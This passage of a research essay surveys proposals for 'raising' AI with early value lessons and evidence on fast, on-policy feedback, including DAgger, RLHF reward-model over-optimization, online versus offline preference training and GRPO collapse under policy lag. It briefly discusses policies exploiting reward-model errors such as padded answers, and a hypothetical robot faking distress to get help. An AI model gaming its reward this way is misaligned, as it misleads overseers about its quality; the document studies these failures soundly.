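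They propose four changes to the pretraining text. All of it would be written from the point of view of a single "I", so that *Moby Dick* begins with a remark such as "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*." Facts would be presented as part of an experience, such as a kind grandfather explaining forestry and talking about looking after the land. The "I" would take part in social life as a student, friend or relative. The material would run from simple to complex, starting with definitions of honesty, then moving to historical cases of corruption, and finally to hard dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law.

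None of this requires the model to interact slowly with its teachers. The conversations, including the grandfather's part, are scripts for the model to predict. Aydin and colleagues say explicitly that they don't want live dialogue from the start, because the model has to learn basic language first. Another language model would do the rewriting, on a scale of terabytes or more. One terabyte of English is roughly 170 billion words, and a person speaking 150 words a minute without a break would need about 2,100 years to say them, so an upbringing of this size is possible only if no human has to deliver it.

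The teacher in this scheme is one of the models whose values Aydin and colleagues consider superficial. They argue that such a model can still write good lessons in a protected setting, because it behaves well when nobody is trying to subvert it, and that the student will absorb the values more deeply than the teacher did. That might work, but the student would absorb the teacher's mistakes just as deeply. A model with deeply absorbed values would also be harder to adapt to new uses, a drawback Aydin and colleagues acknowledge.

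Their essay outlines a research programme but reports no trained model. Anyone who tests it should make the four changes one at a time, because if a model trained with all four resisted misuse better than an ordinary one, the reason might be the first-person framing, the order, or the much larger number of passages about decent behaviour. Researchers have run experiments on moving value training earlier, and their results are more relevant to this proposal than any comparison with children.

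### Rules that a program can check

Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, added explicit rules to this kind of upbringing. Values that a model absorbs from stories are hard to inspect. Drechsler and Plump therefore write some of them as properties that a program can check, each with a priority, and use the checks throughout the model's development. For each possible action $a$, the program counts the violations at each priority level $p$:

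$$V_p(a) = \sum_{i \,:\, \text{priority}(i) = p} v_i(a)$$

where $v_i(a)$ is 1 if the action violates property $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The program compares two actions from the highest level down, and the first level at which their counts differ decides. Suppose an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth endangers a life (priority 100), while lying violates truthfulness (priority 50), so the program prefers the lie. Nobody had to write an exception for lies that save lives. Developers can also mark a property as strict, and the program then rejects any action that violates it as long as some alternative doesn't.

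When two actions have the same counts at every level, the program reports that it can't decide. Drechsler and Plump suggest passing these cases to a teacher or a policy process and turning them into new, progressively harder lessons. This would make good use of slow human attention, since the program would leave only the ties for people to settle.

The difficulty is that another system has to label each action with terms such as "deliberate lie" or "violates autonomy". The program receives only these labelled descriptions, not the conversation itself. If the other system labels manipulation as honest advice, the program will produce the wrong answer even though its logic is correct, and there will be no tie to alert a human. So far, Drechsler and Plump have built only the program that compares actions, written in C, and have not used it to raise a model.

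The proposals agree on less than their shared talk of childhood suggests.

| Source | Values early? | Ordered or social lessons? | Human time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | Not discussed | Yes, with two-way communication | About as much work as for a child, with no set duration |
| Ana, in Chiang's novella | Not discussed | Yes, other minds are essential | Yes, wherever people have to teach |
| Bieger and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in moral stages | No, but with stops for inspection |
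| The extended childhood | Yes, while power is still limited | Yes, with programmers | Yes, though the reply wanted faster supervision |
| Aydin and colleagues | Yes, from the first token | Yes, in scripts | No |
| Drechsler and Plump | Yes | Yes, built partly from hard cases | No, people settle what the rules can't |

### What an upbringing has to work on

A loving upbringing works on children partly because they are born with drives that respond to it, such as compassion and a wish for approval. An AI may have no such drives, and without them the same upbringing might have little effect. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth in affectionate homes, and some of these attempts have ended in serious injuries.

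This objection is serious because, under the update formula, a robot's weights change only when there is a gradient, and a gradient requires a rule that turns events into errors or rewards. If a teacher comforts a robot and no rule connects the comfort to the robot's weights, the robot learns nothing from it. If the rule rewards making paperclips, the robot may learn from being comforted that looking upset gets it more help making them, without learning to be kind.

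A related worry is that an AI that keeps learning after its release might lose its early lessons, just as grown children who move to a distant city often drop the habits their parents taught them. It might instead settle into whatever behaviour its reward rule and the outside world reinforce. The early lessons could still matter a great deal if the AI made irreversible decisions, or changed its own code, before later experience erased them.

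One answer is to build an AI's drives before raising it. Researchers would work out how the human brain produces compassion and the desire for approval, build equivalents into the AI, perhaps leave out spite, and then have a family raise it. But nobody understands those parts of the brain well enough yet.

A pretrained language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing how people respond to trust, unfairness and affection. It can produce those responses whether or not it has anything like the drives behind them, so lessons about values can select and strengthen some of them. But the same writing also taught it how cruel and dishonest people behave. Aydin and colleagues call the result a "mixture of personas", and they intend their single "I" to select one of them.

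This answer supports giving a model social lessons but weakens the case for starting them at the first token. If imitating human writing does for a model what instinct does for a child, a moral lesson has almost nothing to build on in a model that has read very little. The best time might be early in training, after the model can follow a story about a broken promise but before its other habits become fixed.

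### The price of human time

If an AI could learn a thousand times faster than a person, twenty years of experience would take about a week. Suppose its upbringing also required 5,000 hours of conversation with people. One copy talking around the clock would need 208 days, so nearly all of the training time would be spent waiting for humans. A company could finish months earlier by skipping the conversations, so it would be tempted to decide that they were unnecessary.

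Developers could have the AI learn mostly by watching people on video, which they can speed up. They could also let 100 copies talk to 100 people at once and then merge what the copies had learned. The people would still do 5,000 hours of work, but it would take only 50 hours on the clock. Copies that talk at the same time can't build on each other's conversations, though, because they all start from the same version of the model. So the time needed, $T$, has a lower limit:

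$$T \geq \max\left(\frac{H}{n},\; L\right)$$

$H$ is the total number of hours with people, $n$ is the number of copies, and $L$ is the length of the longest chain of lessons that each need a person and depend on the previous lesson. If 200 of the 5,000 hours form such a chain, the upbringing takes at least 200 hours, however many copies there are. With teachers working in shifts, that is a little over eight days.

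Whether an AI needs a slow upbringing therefore depends on the size of $L$. Ana's twenty years would follow if nearly all of experience had to happen in a single sequence, with a person involved at every step. Learning to trust a particular person may work this way, since it takes a history with that person. But a thousand separate conversations can teach an AI that people generally dislike being lied to, so that lesson probably doesn't require such a sequence.

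## The view that feedback should be fast and fresh

People who favour fast, fresh feedback point out that a learner changes as it learns, so lessons prepared for an earlier version may not fit the current one. They conclude that a teacher should respond to what the learner is doing now. Robotics researchers developed this argument for machines that learn by imitation, and others later applied it to language models.

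### Copying an expert driver

The simplest way to teach a machine to drive is to record an expert and train the machine to predict what the expert did in each situation. Researchers call this behaviour cloning. Its weakness is that recordings of a good driver contain almost no examples of a car about to leave the road. A learner that drifts slightly to the left gets a view unlike anything in the recordings, so it steers worse and drifts further.

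Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a simple program to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart by learning from a human driver. The program set the steering five times a second, on a track from which the kart could fall into space. More laps of expert driving did not reduce its falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the learner had no examples of what to do when it was right up against one, and it often got stuck there.

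Their remedy was DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task, and a program records every situation it gets into.
3. The expert supplies the action it would have taken in each of those situations.
4. The developers add these answers to all the earlier data and retrain the learner on the whole set.
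5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for several rounds and keep the version that does best in testing.

When the kart heads for the edge, the system now gets an example of how to steer away. With about 1,000 new examples per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

Ross and colleagues also tried letting the expert take the controls some of the time in step 2. In Mario this worked slightly better than having the learner always play, because when the learner played alone in the early rounds, it produced many near-identical records of Mario stuck in one place.

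DAgger helped less when the learner's mistakes had little effect on its next inputs. In a handwriting test, a program read words letter by letter, using its guess at each letter to help identify the next. DAgger raised its accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%.

### How mistakes add up

Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert at a fraction $\epsilon$ of steps. If $J(\pi)$ is the learner's total expected cost and $J(\pi^*)$ the expert's, then training on fixed recordings guarantees only that

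$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

For a learner trained to make few errors in the situations it gets into itself, the guarantee is

$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the extra cost is at most 0.01 × 100² = 100 for fixed recordings. For interactive teaching with $u = 1$, it is at most 0.01 × 100 = 1, plus a constant from DAgger's full guarantee.

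An extra cost of 100 over 100 steps would mean failing at every step, which is more than a 1% error rate can cause, but the true figure can still be high. If a kart has a 1% chance of leaving the road at each step and never gets back, the chance that it has left by step $t$ is $1 - 0.99^t$. Adding these chances over 100 steps gives an expected total of about 37 steps off the road, compared with 1 if the kart always recovers at once.

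The advantage therefore depends on whether mistakes can be corrected. If one mistake ruins the rest of the run even when the expert takes over, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the two guarantees are the same.

The comparison of 100 with 1 also uses the same $\epsilon$ for both methods, although $\epsilon$ is defined differently for each. For fixed recordings, it is the error rate in the expert's situations, while for DAgger it is the error rate of the best single policy across all the situations that came up during training. The situations in DAgger's training are more varied, so a simple learner may make more errors in them.

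DAgger's guarantee also assumes that the loss function has a simple bowl shape, which isn't true for deep neural networks, and that the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to $uT$. The expert has to give good answers in situations it would never have got into itself.

### When recordings are enough

Foster, Block and Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that learning from recordings can avoid the $T^2$. They studied behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is also used to train language models to predict the next token, and they counted errors by whole runs instead of by steps.

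Let $\rho$ be the probability that the learner departs from the expert at least once in a run. Until its first departure, the learner is still in situations that the expert's recordings cover. If a run can cost at most $R$, then

$$\text{extra cost} \leq R\rho$$

With $R = 100$, a learner that departs from the expert in 1% of runs scores at most 1 point worse than the expert on average. But a learner with a 1% chance of error at each of 100 steps departs in 63% of runs. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, Foster and colleagues proved that $\rho$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of recordings. The length of the runs doesn't affect this rate unless longer runs require a more complicated policy.

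They also proved that no interactive method can beat this in general. Even in a problem with only two situations and two actions, every learner needs about as many runs as their bound implies, whether or not it can question the expert.

For this result to hold, the learner must be able to represent the expert's behaviour exactly and must use the same weights at every step, as a language model does. When a separate policy handles each step, interaction can still help.

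Foster and colleagues also constructed cases in which interaction helps a great deal:

- The expert's first move is very hard to copy, but a mistake there is easy to correct on the second move. An interactive learner can skip the hard lesson and learn the correction.
- The teacher reports how much each possible action would cost, not just which one is best.
- The learner can visit a situation that reveals what the expert is trying to do, but that the expert never enters.

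They describe some of these examples as "somewhat contrived". The condition that the learner can represent the expert is more likely to fail in practice. Ross and colleagues steered their kart with a linear formula applied to an image of 25 by 19 pixels. That formula almost certainly could not reproduce a human driver, so DAgger's success there is compatible with the newer theory. A large neural network copying another of the same design needs an interactive teacher much less.

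### A reward model that goes out of date

Sun (2023) pointed out in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* that developers can easily generate the situations their language model gets into, because each new situation is just the text so far plus the token the model has chosen. Having people judge every response usually costs too much, so RLHF uses a reward model instead.

DAgger's argument about recovering from mistakes applies less well to text. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) notes that an ordinary language model can't delete a bad token, so it can't get back to where it was. But a model that reasons at length can write that its last step was wrong and try again, which is closer to a kart steering back onto the road.

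In RLHF, drift also makes the reward model stale, because the policy keeps changing. Training then steers the policy towards the reward model's mistakes. Suppose 1,000 answers are equally good, and the reward model's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring answer will be overrated by about 3.2 points on average, compared with about 1.5 if there were only ten answers. Optimizing harder for high scores therefore favors answers with larger errors, even when the reward model has no overall bias.

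The result is the over-optimization described earlier. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), training against a fixed reward model usually improves the policy by human standards at first but then often makes it worse. Researchers can study this cheaply by replacing human raters with a large "gold" reward model and training a smaller one on its judgements. Larger reward models and more data reduce the problem.

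Fresh labels correct the reward model errors that the policy has learned to exploit. Suppose the policy has learned that long answers score well. Raters who compare its current answers will see many long ones, some good and some padded, and their choices will train the next reward model to tell the good from the padded. The old comparisons may have contained too few long answers for that.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated relabelling with a small, 410-million-parameter policy and a much larger gold model as the rater. In each of four rounds, the gold model ranked the policy's latest answers to 1,000 instructions, the researchers trained a new reward model, and the policy trained against it for 6,000 steps. Over-optimization generally fell from round to round, but most methods improved little after the third, and some over-optimization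 remained after the fourth.

Keeping the comparisons from every round worked much better than using only the latest ones, which matches DAgger's rule of retraining on all the data. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was reliable, while policies that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimization. Fresh labels can correct the reward model, but the policy may still keep what it learned from the old one.

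### Why each round can teach more than the last

A newer theorem concerns how much a system can learn from its teacher's judgements. Suppose the ideal policy would often give a certain answer, but the current policy gives it once in 1,000 attempts. If raters compare two answers at a time, only about two comparisons in 1,000 will include it. If a round of training makes that answer ten times as common, about ten times as many comparisons in a new batch of the same size will include it.

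Researchers call this property coverage. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analysed how it changes during training. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on comparisons without building a separate reward model. In the on-policy version, the current policy writes a new batch of answers each round and a teacher compares them. Leaving out some detail, their bound on the policy's distance from the target after the next round is

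$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{A\,C(r_k)}{n}$$

Here $r_k$ is the distance after round $k$, $n$ is the number of comparisons per round, and $A$ combines the constants. The coverage penalty $C(r)$ for a policy at distance $r$ equals 1 at the target and can grow as fast as $e^{2r}$. Getting closer to the target lowers the penalty, so the next batch moves the policy closer still.

The table shows the effect for invented numbers, with a starting distance of 3, the worst-case penalty $e^{2r}$, and batches for which $n/A = 200$. In the last column, the starting policy writes all the answers, and the learner trains on every batch collected so far.

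| Batches used | Distance with new answers each round | Distance with answers from the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

Reaching 0.08 would take more than 300 batches with answers from the starting policy alone. Kim and colleagues proved that, in general, the number of comparisons needed offline grows at least as fast as $C/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target error and $C$ is the initial coverage penalty. The number needed for on-policy learning also grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, but $C$ multiplies a separate term, roughly $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. When $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $1/\varepsilon^2$ is 10,000 and $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ is about 4.6.

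The batches have to be large enough, however. With $n/A = 40$ in the same example, the bound after one round would be 3.2, no better than the starting distance. A company that shortened its rounds by collecting very few judgements in each could lose the benefit altogether.

The proof also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the policy is a simple function of fixed features of each answer, and that some setting of the policy's weights matches the target exactly. Real language models are far more complicated.

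The teacher's judgements must also reflect the true preferences. If they are consistently wrong, the policy moves towards the teacher's preferences instead. Kim and colleagues warn that repeated training on one AI judge can make a policy overfit to that judge, so fast feedback from a biased teacher may only teach the bias faster.

They also reduced the number of rounds needed to two by drawing half the answers from the current policy and half from a fixed set that the developers choose in advance to be as informative as possible. Well-chosen old material can therefore replace much of the fresh material, at least when developers know which features of an answer matter.

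### Fresh answers without fresh judgements

Kim and colleagues' theorem assumes that the teacher supplies new judgements every round, but much online training doesn't include them. Swamy and colleagues argue that training against a fixed reward model can't add information about what people want. All the reward model's information about human preferences came from the original comparisons, and some of what they contained may have been lost when the model was trained.

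Online and offline training on the same comparisons provably lead to the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of preferences and training finds the best solution in each case. In practice, online training usually does better, so at least one of these conditions must not hold.

They favour the explanation that judging an output is often easier than producing one. A model may need fewer examples to learn to recognize a good summary than to learn to write one. Training a reward model solves the easier problem first, and reinforcement learning then looks only for policies that do well by that fairly simple standard. The benefit comes from making better use of the old judgements.

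If this is right, the benefit should disappear when writing is no harder than judging. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports two tests of this. When the summaries were only two words long, a round of online training raised the model's win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the other test, online training gave no improvement. The score there depended on how closely a summary matched a hidden reference text, so a perfect judge would have to know that text and could write a perfect summary by copying it.

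Fresh answers can also keep a policy from drifting toward answers its training data doesn't cover. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, where the starting model only ever writes the first two. Offline DPO compares only those two, so it can give the third some probability without increasing its training loss. If the policy writes its own answers during training, the third will turn up, and the penalty for departing from the starting model will push its probability back down, even if nobody ever judges that answer.

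### Counting in updates

None of these results includes a variable for elapsed time. DAgger's guarantee depends on the number of steps in the task and the number of rounds, and Kim and colleagues count rounds and comparisons. In both cases, the learner stays the same while the teacher works, so an expert could take a week to correct a lap of driving and the corrections would still apply to the current version of the learner.

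Feedback goes stale if training continues while the raters work, as it would at the hypothetical company that makes 200 updates a day. Either faster raters or slower training would reduce the lag. At 20 updates a day, the same raters would be only a tenth as many updates behind. So when the teachers are people, the case for fresh feedback can be a reason to slow down training.

The number of updates is only a rough measure of staleness. Ten updates with a high learning rate may change a policy's answers more than 1,000 updates with a low one. Developers could instead measure how much the policy has changed since the last human judgements, for example by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and ask for new judgements whenever the change passes a set threshold. This might happen every few hours early in training and perhaps once a month later on.

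## Does feedback gathered during training beat feedback gathered before it?

In most experiments, feedback gathered during training works better than feedback gathered before it, but the size of the advantage depends on the learner, the task and the training method. A weak model sometimes learns more from older answers written by others. Some experiments collect new judgements as the policy changes, while others only generate new answers.

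### New labels for a changing policy

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players that never saw their own scores. A judge compared pairs of one- to two-second clips, and the agents trained against a reward model fitted to those comparisons. The judge normally made comparisons throughout training, but in one variant made them all at the start.

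That variant did poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept the same volley going forever. The reward model had captured only part of the goal. A beginner misses the ball constantly and rarely wins a point, so the reward model may have learned more from the early clips about losing points than about scoring them.

In this test, the judge was a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. The agents got the same number of labels in both versions, 700 for the robots and generally 5,500 for Atari. Since the labels were equally accurate and equally numerous, the later ones helped because they covered behaviour that the early clips didn't contain.

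In other runs, human contractors judged the clips, and their working hours did affect the results. A robot called Hopper made irregular progress because one contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule. On the Atari games, agents trained on human labels often did only as well as agents trained on 40% fewer labels from the program. Christiano and colleagues list the contractors' uneven pace as one possible reason, since a burst of labelling covers only clips of what the agent happens to be doing at the time.

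Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, made the same comparison with language and human judges. They trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. In both versions people gave 60,000 labels, each time picking the best of four summaries, and the policy made 2 million attempts. Offline, every label concerned a summary by the original model. Online, people kept labelling the current policy's summaries, and the number of labels required before attempt $n$ was

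$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{n}{T}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of labels at the start, $N$ the final number, and $T$ the total number of attempts. Halfway through training, when $n/T$ was 0.5, people had supplied 75% of the labels due after the start. If the labellers fell behind this schedule, training paused, so slow labelling lengthened the run without making the reward model more out of date.

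In the paper's table of results, labellers preferred the online model's summaries for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, though the introduction gives 71% for Reddit. Each figure covers 1,024 texts, so the choice of texts adds little noise, but variation between training runs adds much more. The Reddit model trained on 60,000 online labels won only 40% of comparisons against one trained on 30,000, which makes sense only if luck in training can move a result by ten points or more. The online advantage appeared on both datasets, which is some evidence that it is real, but its size is very uncertain.

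Online training had no advantage on two simpler tasks, which were to continue a story for 24 tokens in a happy or a vividly descriptive style. With 5,000 labels each, online and offline training split the labellers' votes 50–50 and 52–48. Raising the number of labels to 20,000 didn't help. The reward model had probably learned all it needed from the first batch.

Ziegler and colleagues nevertheless recommended against fully online collection. A bug in any one of labelling, reward model training or policy training stopped all three. Quality control was also harder, because by the time the labelling company identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have been trained on that worker's judgements. The researchers proposed labelling in batches instead, with the reward model frozen while the policy trains. Each batch can take much longer than a live system would allow, which leaves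 time to check the labels. Anthropic later used a similar schedule. Its 2022 report on RLHF, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes updating the reward models and policies about once a week and sending the new policies back to the crowdworkers.

### New answers, old judgements

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested whether new answers help even when they are judged using only labels collected before training. A preference model with 11 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers from four public datasets in place of people. In the offline version, a policy with 770 million parameters trained directly on those labels. In the online version, a second preference model learned from the same labels and then judged new pairs of answers that the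 policy wrote during training.

A policy's score depends partly on how far it has moved from its starting point, so Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal Kullback–Leibler divergence from that point. Online training generally did better at the same distance, and its best scores were higher on all four datasets. If anything, the comparison favoured offline training, because the offline results included runs with several learning rates and penalty strengths, while the online runs used one fixed setting.

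They then saved all the answers and judgements from an online run, 4,000 batches of 32, and trained a fresh copy of the starting model on them. When the copy received them in the original order, it performed like the online policy, apart from small differences due to rounding. This is the expected result if timing doesn't matter, since the copy received the same data in the same order, only later.

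When Tang and colleagues shuffled the recording, the copy trained on it did little better than an ordinary offline policy on most datasets. A little shuffling did no harm, but performance fell sharply beyond a certain amount. Both copies saw the same examples, so the difference came from whether each example arrived while the learner was still giving similar answers.

Other experiments tested simpler explanations for the gap:

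| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online answers are more varied | Train on the shuffled recording | Little gain, except on Chatbot Arena data |
| The offline answers are too poor | Train offline on answers from the finished online policy | Only slightly better than the starting model |
| Offline policies are bad at telling good answers from bad | Compare their accuracy as judges with the quality of their writing | Almost no correlation |
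| The training method pushes down losing answers | Train only on the winner of each pair | A gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena data |
| The policies are too small | Use policies of up to 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed but didn't close |

In the second and most surprising result, training on answers from the finished policy worked less well than training on the original dataset, even though the finished policy's answers were much better. Offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model, so that early training covered answers the model might actually write.

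The training method helps to explain why. It rewards the policy for increasing the ratio between the probability of the winning answer and that of the losing one, and this ratio can rise even when the winning answer becomes less likely. Suppose both answers start with a probability of 10%. If the winner falls to 5% and the loser to 1%, the ratio rises from 1 to 5, which counts as progress. But the 14 percentage points they lost have gone to answers that nobody has judged. Training on the policy's own answers can correct this kind of drift. In these experiments, offline training did lower the probability of winning answers.

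Order mattered less under other conditions. When the policy trained only on winning answers, the shuffled recording worked about as well as online training. Shuffling also hurt larger policies less on two of the three tasks tested. Exact order may therefore matter only for fairly small models that learn from contrasts. The advantage of online training over the original offline data held under a wider range of conditions.

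Developers don't have to refresh the answers after every update to get this advantage. Lanchantin and colleagues found that settings between fully online and offline training performed about as well as fully online training, and that all of them clearly beat offline training on mathematics and following instructions.

### When other models' answers teach more

A beginner may learn little from its own attempts. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained three language models for two rounds. In each round, they used either a fixed public dataset or the model's own latest answers, and the same AI judge labelled both kinds of data. The table gives each model's length-corrected win rate, in percent, against reference answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow general instructions.

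| First round | Second round | Llama-3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Fixed | None | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | None | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Fixed | Fixed | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Fixed | Own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own | Fixed | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own | Own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama-3, the strongest of the three models at the start, always gained more from its own answers than from the fixed dataset, while Phi-2, the weakest, always gained more from the dataset. For Zephyr, the better source changed during training. It did best with the fixed dataset first and its own answers second, and scored 11 points lower when the order was reversed.

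Sun and colleagues concluded that training on preferences has two stages. At first a model needs varied examples, because it seldom produces anything the judge would rate highly, and comparing two bad answers doesn't show what a good one looks like. Once it can write good answers itself, the quality of the examples matters more than their variety.

Another of their experiments separates quality from freshness. They trained Zephyr on answers written by Llama-3, which were better but less varied than those in the fixed dataset. In the first round, these raised Zephyr's score by 5.4 points, about as much as its own answers did. In the second round, after a first round on the fixed dataset, Llama-3's answers added 8.6 points, Zephyr's own added 12.5, and more of the fixed dataset added 3.0. Much of the apparent benefit of fresh answers in the second round may therefore come from their quality.

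They suggest choosing between the two kinds of data by having the judge compare the fixed answers with the model's own answers to the same questions, then training on whichever wins more often. This rule usually picked the better option, but it failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own answers. It recommended more of them, when the fixed dataset would have raised Zephyr's score more. The sequence that suited Zephyr also lowered Llama-3's score to 12.7%, about half of where it had started, when used with a different training method.

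### What a model forgets

New training can also damage old abilities. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared fine-tuning on fixed examples with reinforcement learning. Among models that had learned a new task equally well, those trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. Models forgot more when their answers to the new task had moved further from the original model's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

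Suppose a question has two equally correct answers, to which the original model gives probabilities of 20% and 0.1%. Learning to always give the first moves the model $\ln(1/0.2) \approx 1.6$ units from the original, while learning to always give the second moves it $\ln(1/0.001) \approx 6.9$. A model practising on its own answers will produce the first 200 times as often as the second, and will probably learn to give that one. A fixed dataset may contain only the second, perhaps because its author preferred that wording, and the model then has to change much more to learn the same fact.

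Reinforcement learning also differs from fine-tuning in other ways, such as its use of wrong answers and its penalty for drifting. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) examined these differences and traced the reduced forgetting to the on-policy data, not to the penalty. The data can be slightly old. Fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new examples at the start of each pass through the data, even though they weren't refreshed at every update.

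Gathering feedback during training may only be a convenient way of keeping the changes to the model small. Shenfeld and colleagues used a toy problem where they could calculate the smallest change that would solve the new task. They fine-tuned a model on fixed examples chosen to produce that change, and it forgot even less than the model trained by reinforcement learning.

### How much policy lag training can bear

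A system that writes answers and learns from them at the same time always has some policy lag. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, measured how much this lag hurts performance by having a policy write $N$ batches of summaries at once and then learn from them one at a time. With $N = 1$, every summary comes from the current policy. With $N = 64$, the last batch is 63 updates old when the policy learns from it. The run lasted 256 updates, so at this setting the policy wrote new summaries only four times.

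Under PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, one and two batches gave similar results, and larger numbers gave steadily worse ones. But when the researchers plotted win rate against distance from the starting model, the results for every value of $N$ fell along the same curve, and the policies trained on stale data had moved less far along it. At least on these two measures, the lag mostly reduced how much the policies learned rather than changing what they learned.

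PPO did best with no lag but deteriorated quickly as lag increased, and an online version of DPO was the only method that learned a reasonable amount at $N = 64$. Larger policies tolerated lag better. At 2.8 billion parameters, the result for $N = 64$ was close to the best, while at 410 million some results were far from it. Using a larger reward model did not improve tolerance to lag.

Noukhovitch and colleagues then trained a chatbot with 8 billion parameters, using some chips to write answers while others trained it on the previous ones. This meant the chatbot learned from slightly out-of-date answers, but it finished training about 40% sooner than a version that alternated between writing and learning, and GPT-4 judged the two equally good.

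### When training collapses

With some algorithms, too much lag can destroy a model's performance. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common way to train models on problems with checkable answers. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, a program gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and the algorithm computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The update makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative one less probable. If two answers out of eight are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an $A_i$ of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A right answer therefore gets a larger $A_i$ on a hard question than on an easy one.

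Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, used this algorithm without special correction for stale answers. They trained Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems, varying the learning rate and the synchronization interval, which is the number of updates before the copy that writes answers receives new weights. In many runs the reward rose for a while and then suddenly dropped. The table shows how many updates each run lasted, and the results were the same for both model sizes.

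| Learning rate | Interval of 8 | Interval of 16 | Interval of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 0.0000005 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 0.0000002 | No collapse | 160 | 160 |
| 0.0000001 | No collapse | No collapse | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the interval multiplied by the learning rate. All the runs in the table with a product of at most $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ remained stable, and all those with at least $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ collapsed. The largest stable learning rate is therefore roughly inversely proportional to the interval. For example, an interval of 8 was stable at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-7}$. An interval of 32, four times as long, should need about a quarter of that rate, $5 \times 10^{-8}$. In a longer test at those settings, the 3-billion-parameter model trained for about 1,400 updates without collapsing.

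The product of the learning rate and the age of the answers, counted in updates, matters because it approximates how far the learner can move from the version that wrote them. A rule such as "never use answers more than 16 updates old" can be safe at one learning rate and allow training to collapse at another. Song and colleagues suggest that collapse begins when errors from stale answers push the model further in a direction it is already moving, which makes the next answers even staler.

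Lowering the learning rate may only postpone collapse. At an interval of 32, successive reductions delayed it from 32 updates to 64, 160 and 320. In every Llama run that collapsed, the learning rate times the number of updates came to $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$, so collapse may depend on how far the model has moved in total. In the slowest of these runs, the reward showed no sign of trouble through 300 updates. The clearest warning was successive updates starting to point in the same direction, but near the boundary this happened only shortly before the collapse.

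The exact match between runs overstates how closely they agree, because the researchers could record a collapse only when the writing copy received new weights. At an interval of 32, they could record one only at multiples of 32. Most settings had one run, though three repeats of the 3-billion-parameter model at that interval gave the same times. Qwen3-8B, a larger model, followed a similar pattern at an interval of 16 but lasted twice as long at each rate that led to collapse. Researchers therefore have to measure the constants again for each new model and task.

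A lower learning rate can also slow training. If a quarter of the rate means a quarter of the progress per update, a company that adopts a longer interval to keep its chips busy could wait longer for the same result.

### Correcting for old answers

Developers can also change the algorithm. The usual correction compares how probable each token is under the current policy with how probable it was under the policy that wrote it:

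$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{current}}(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token})}$$

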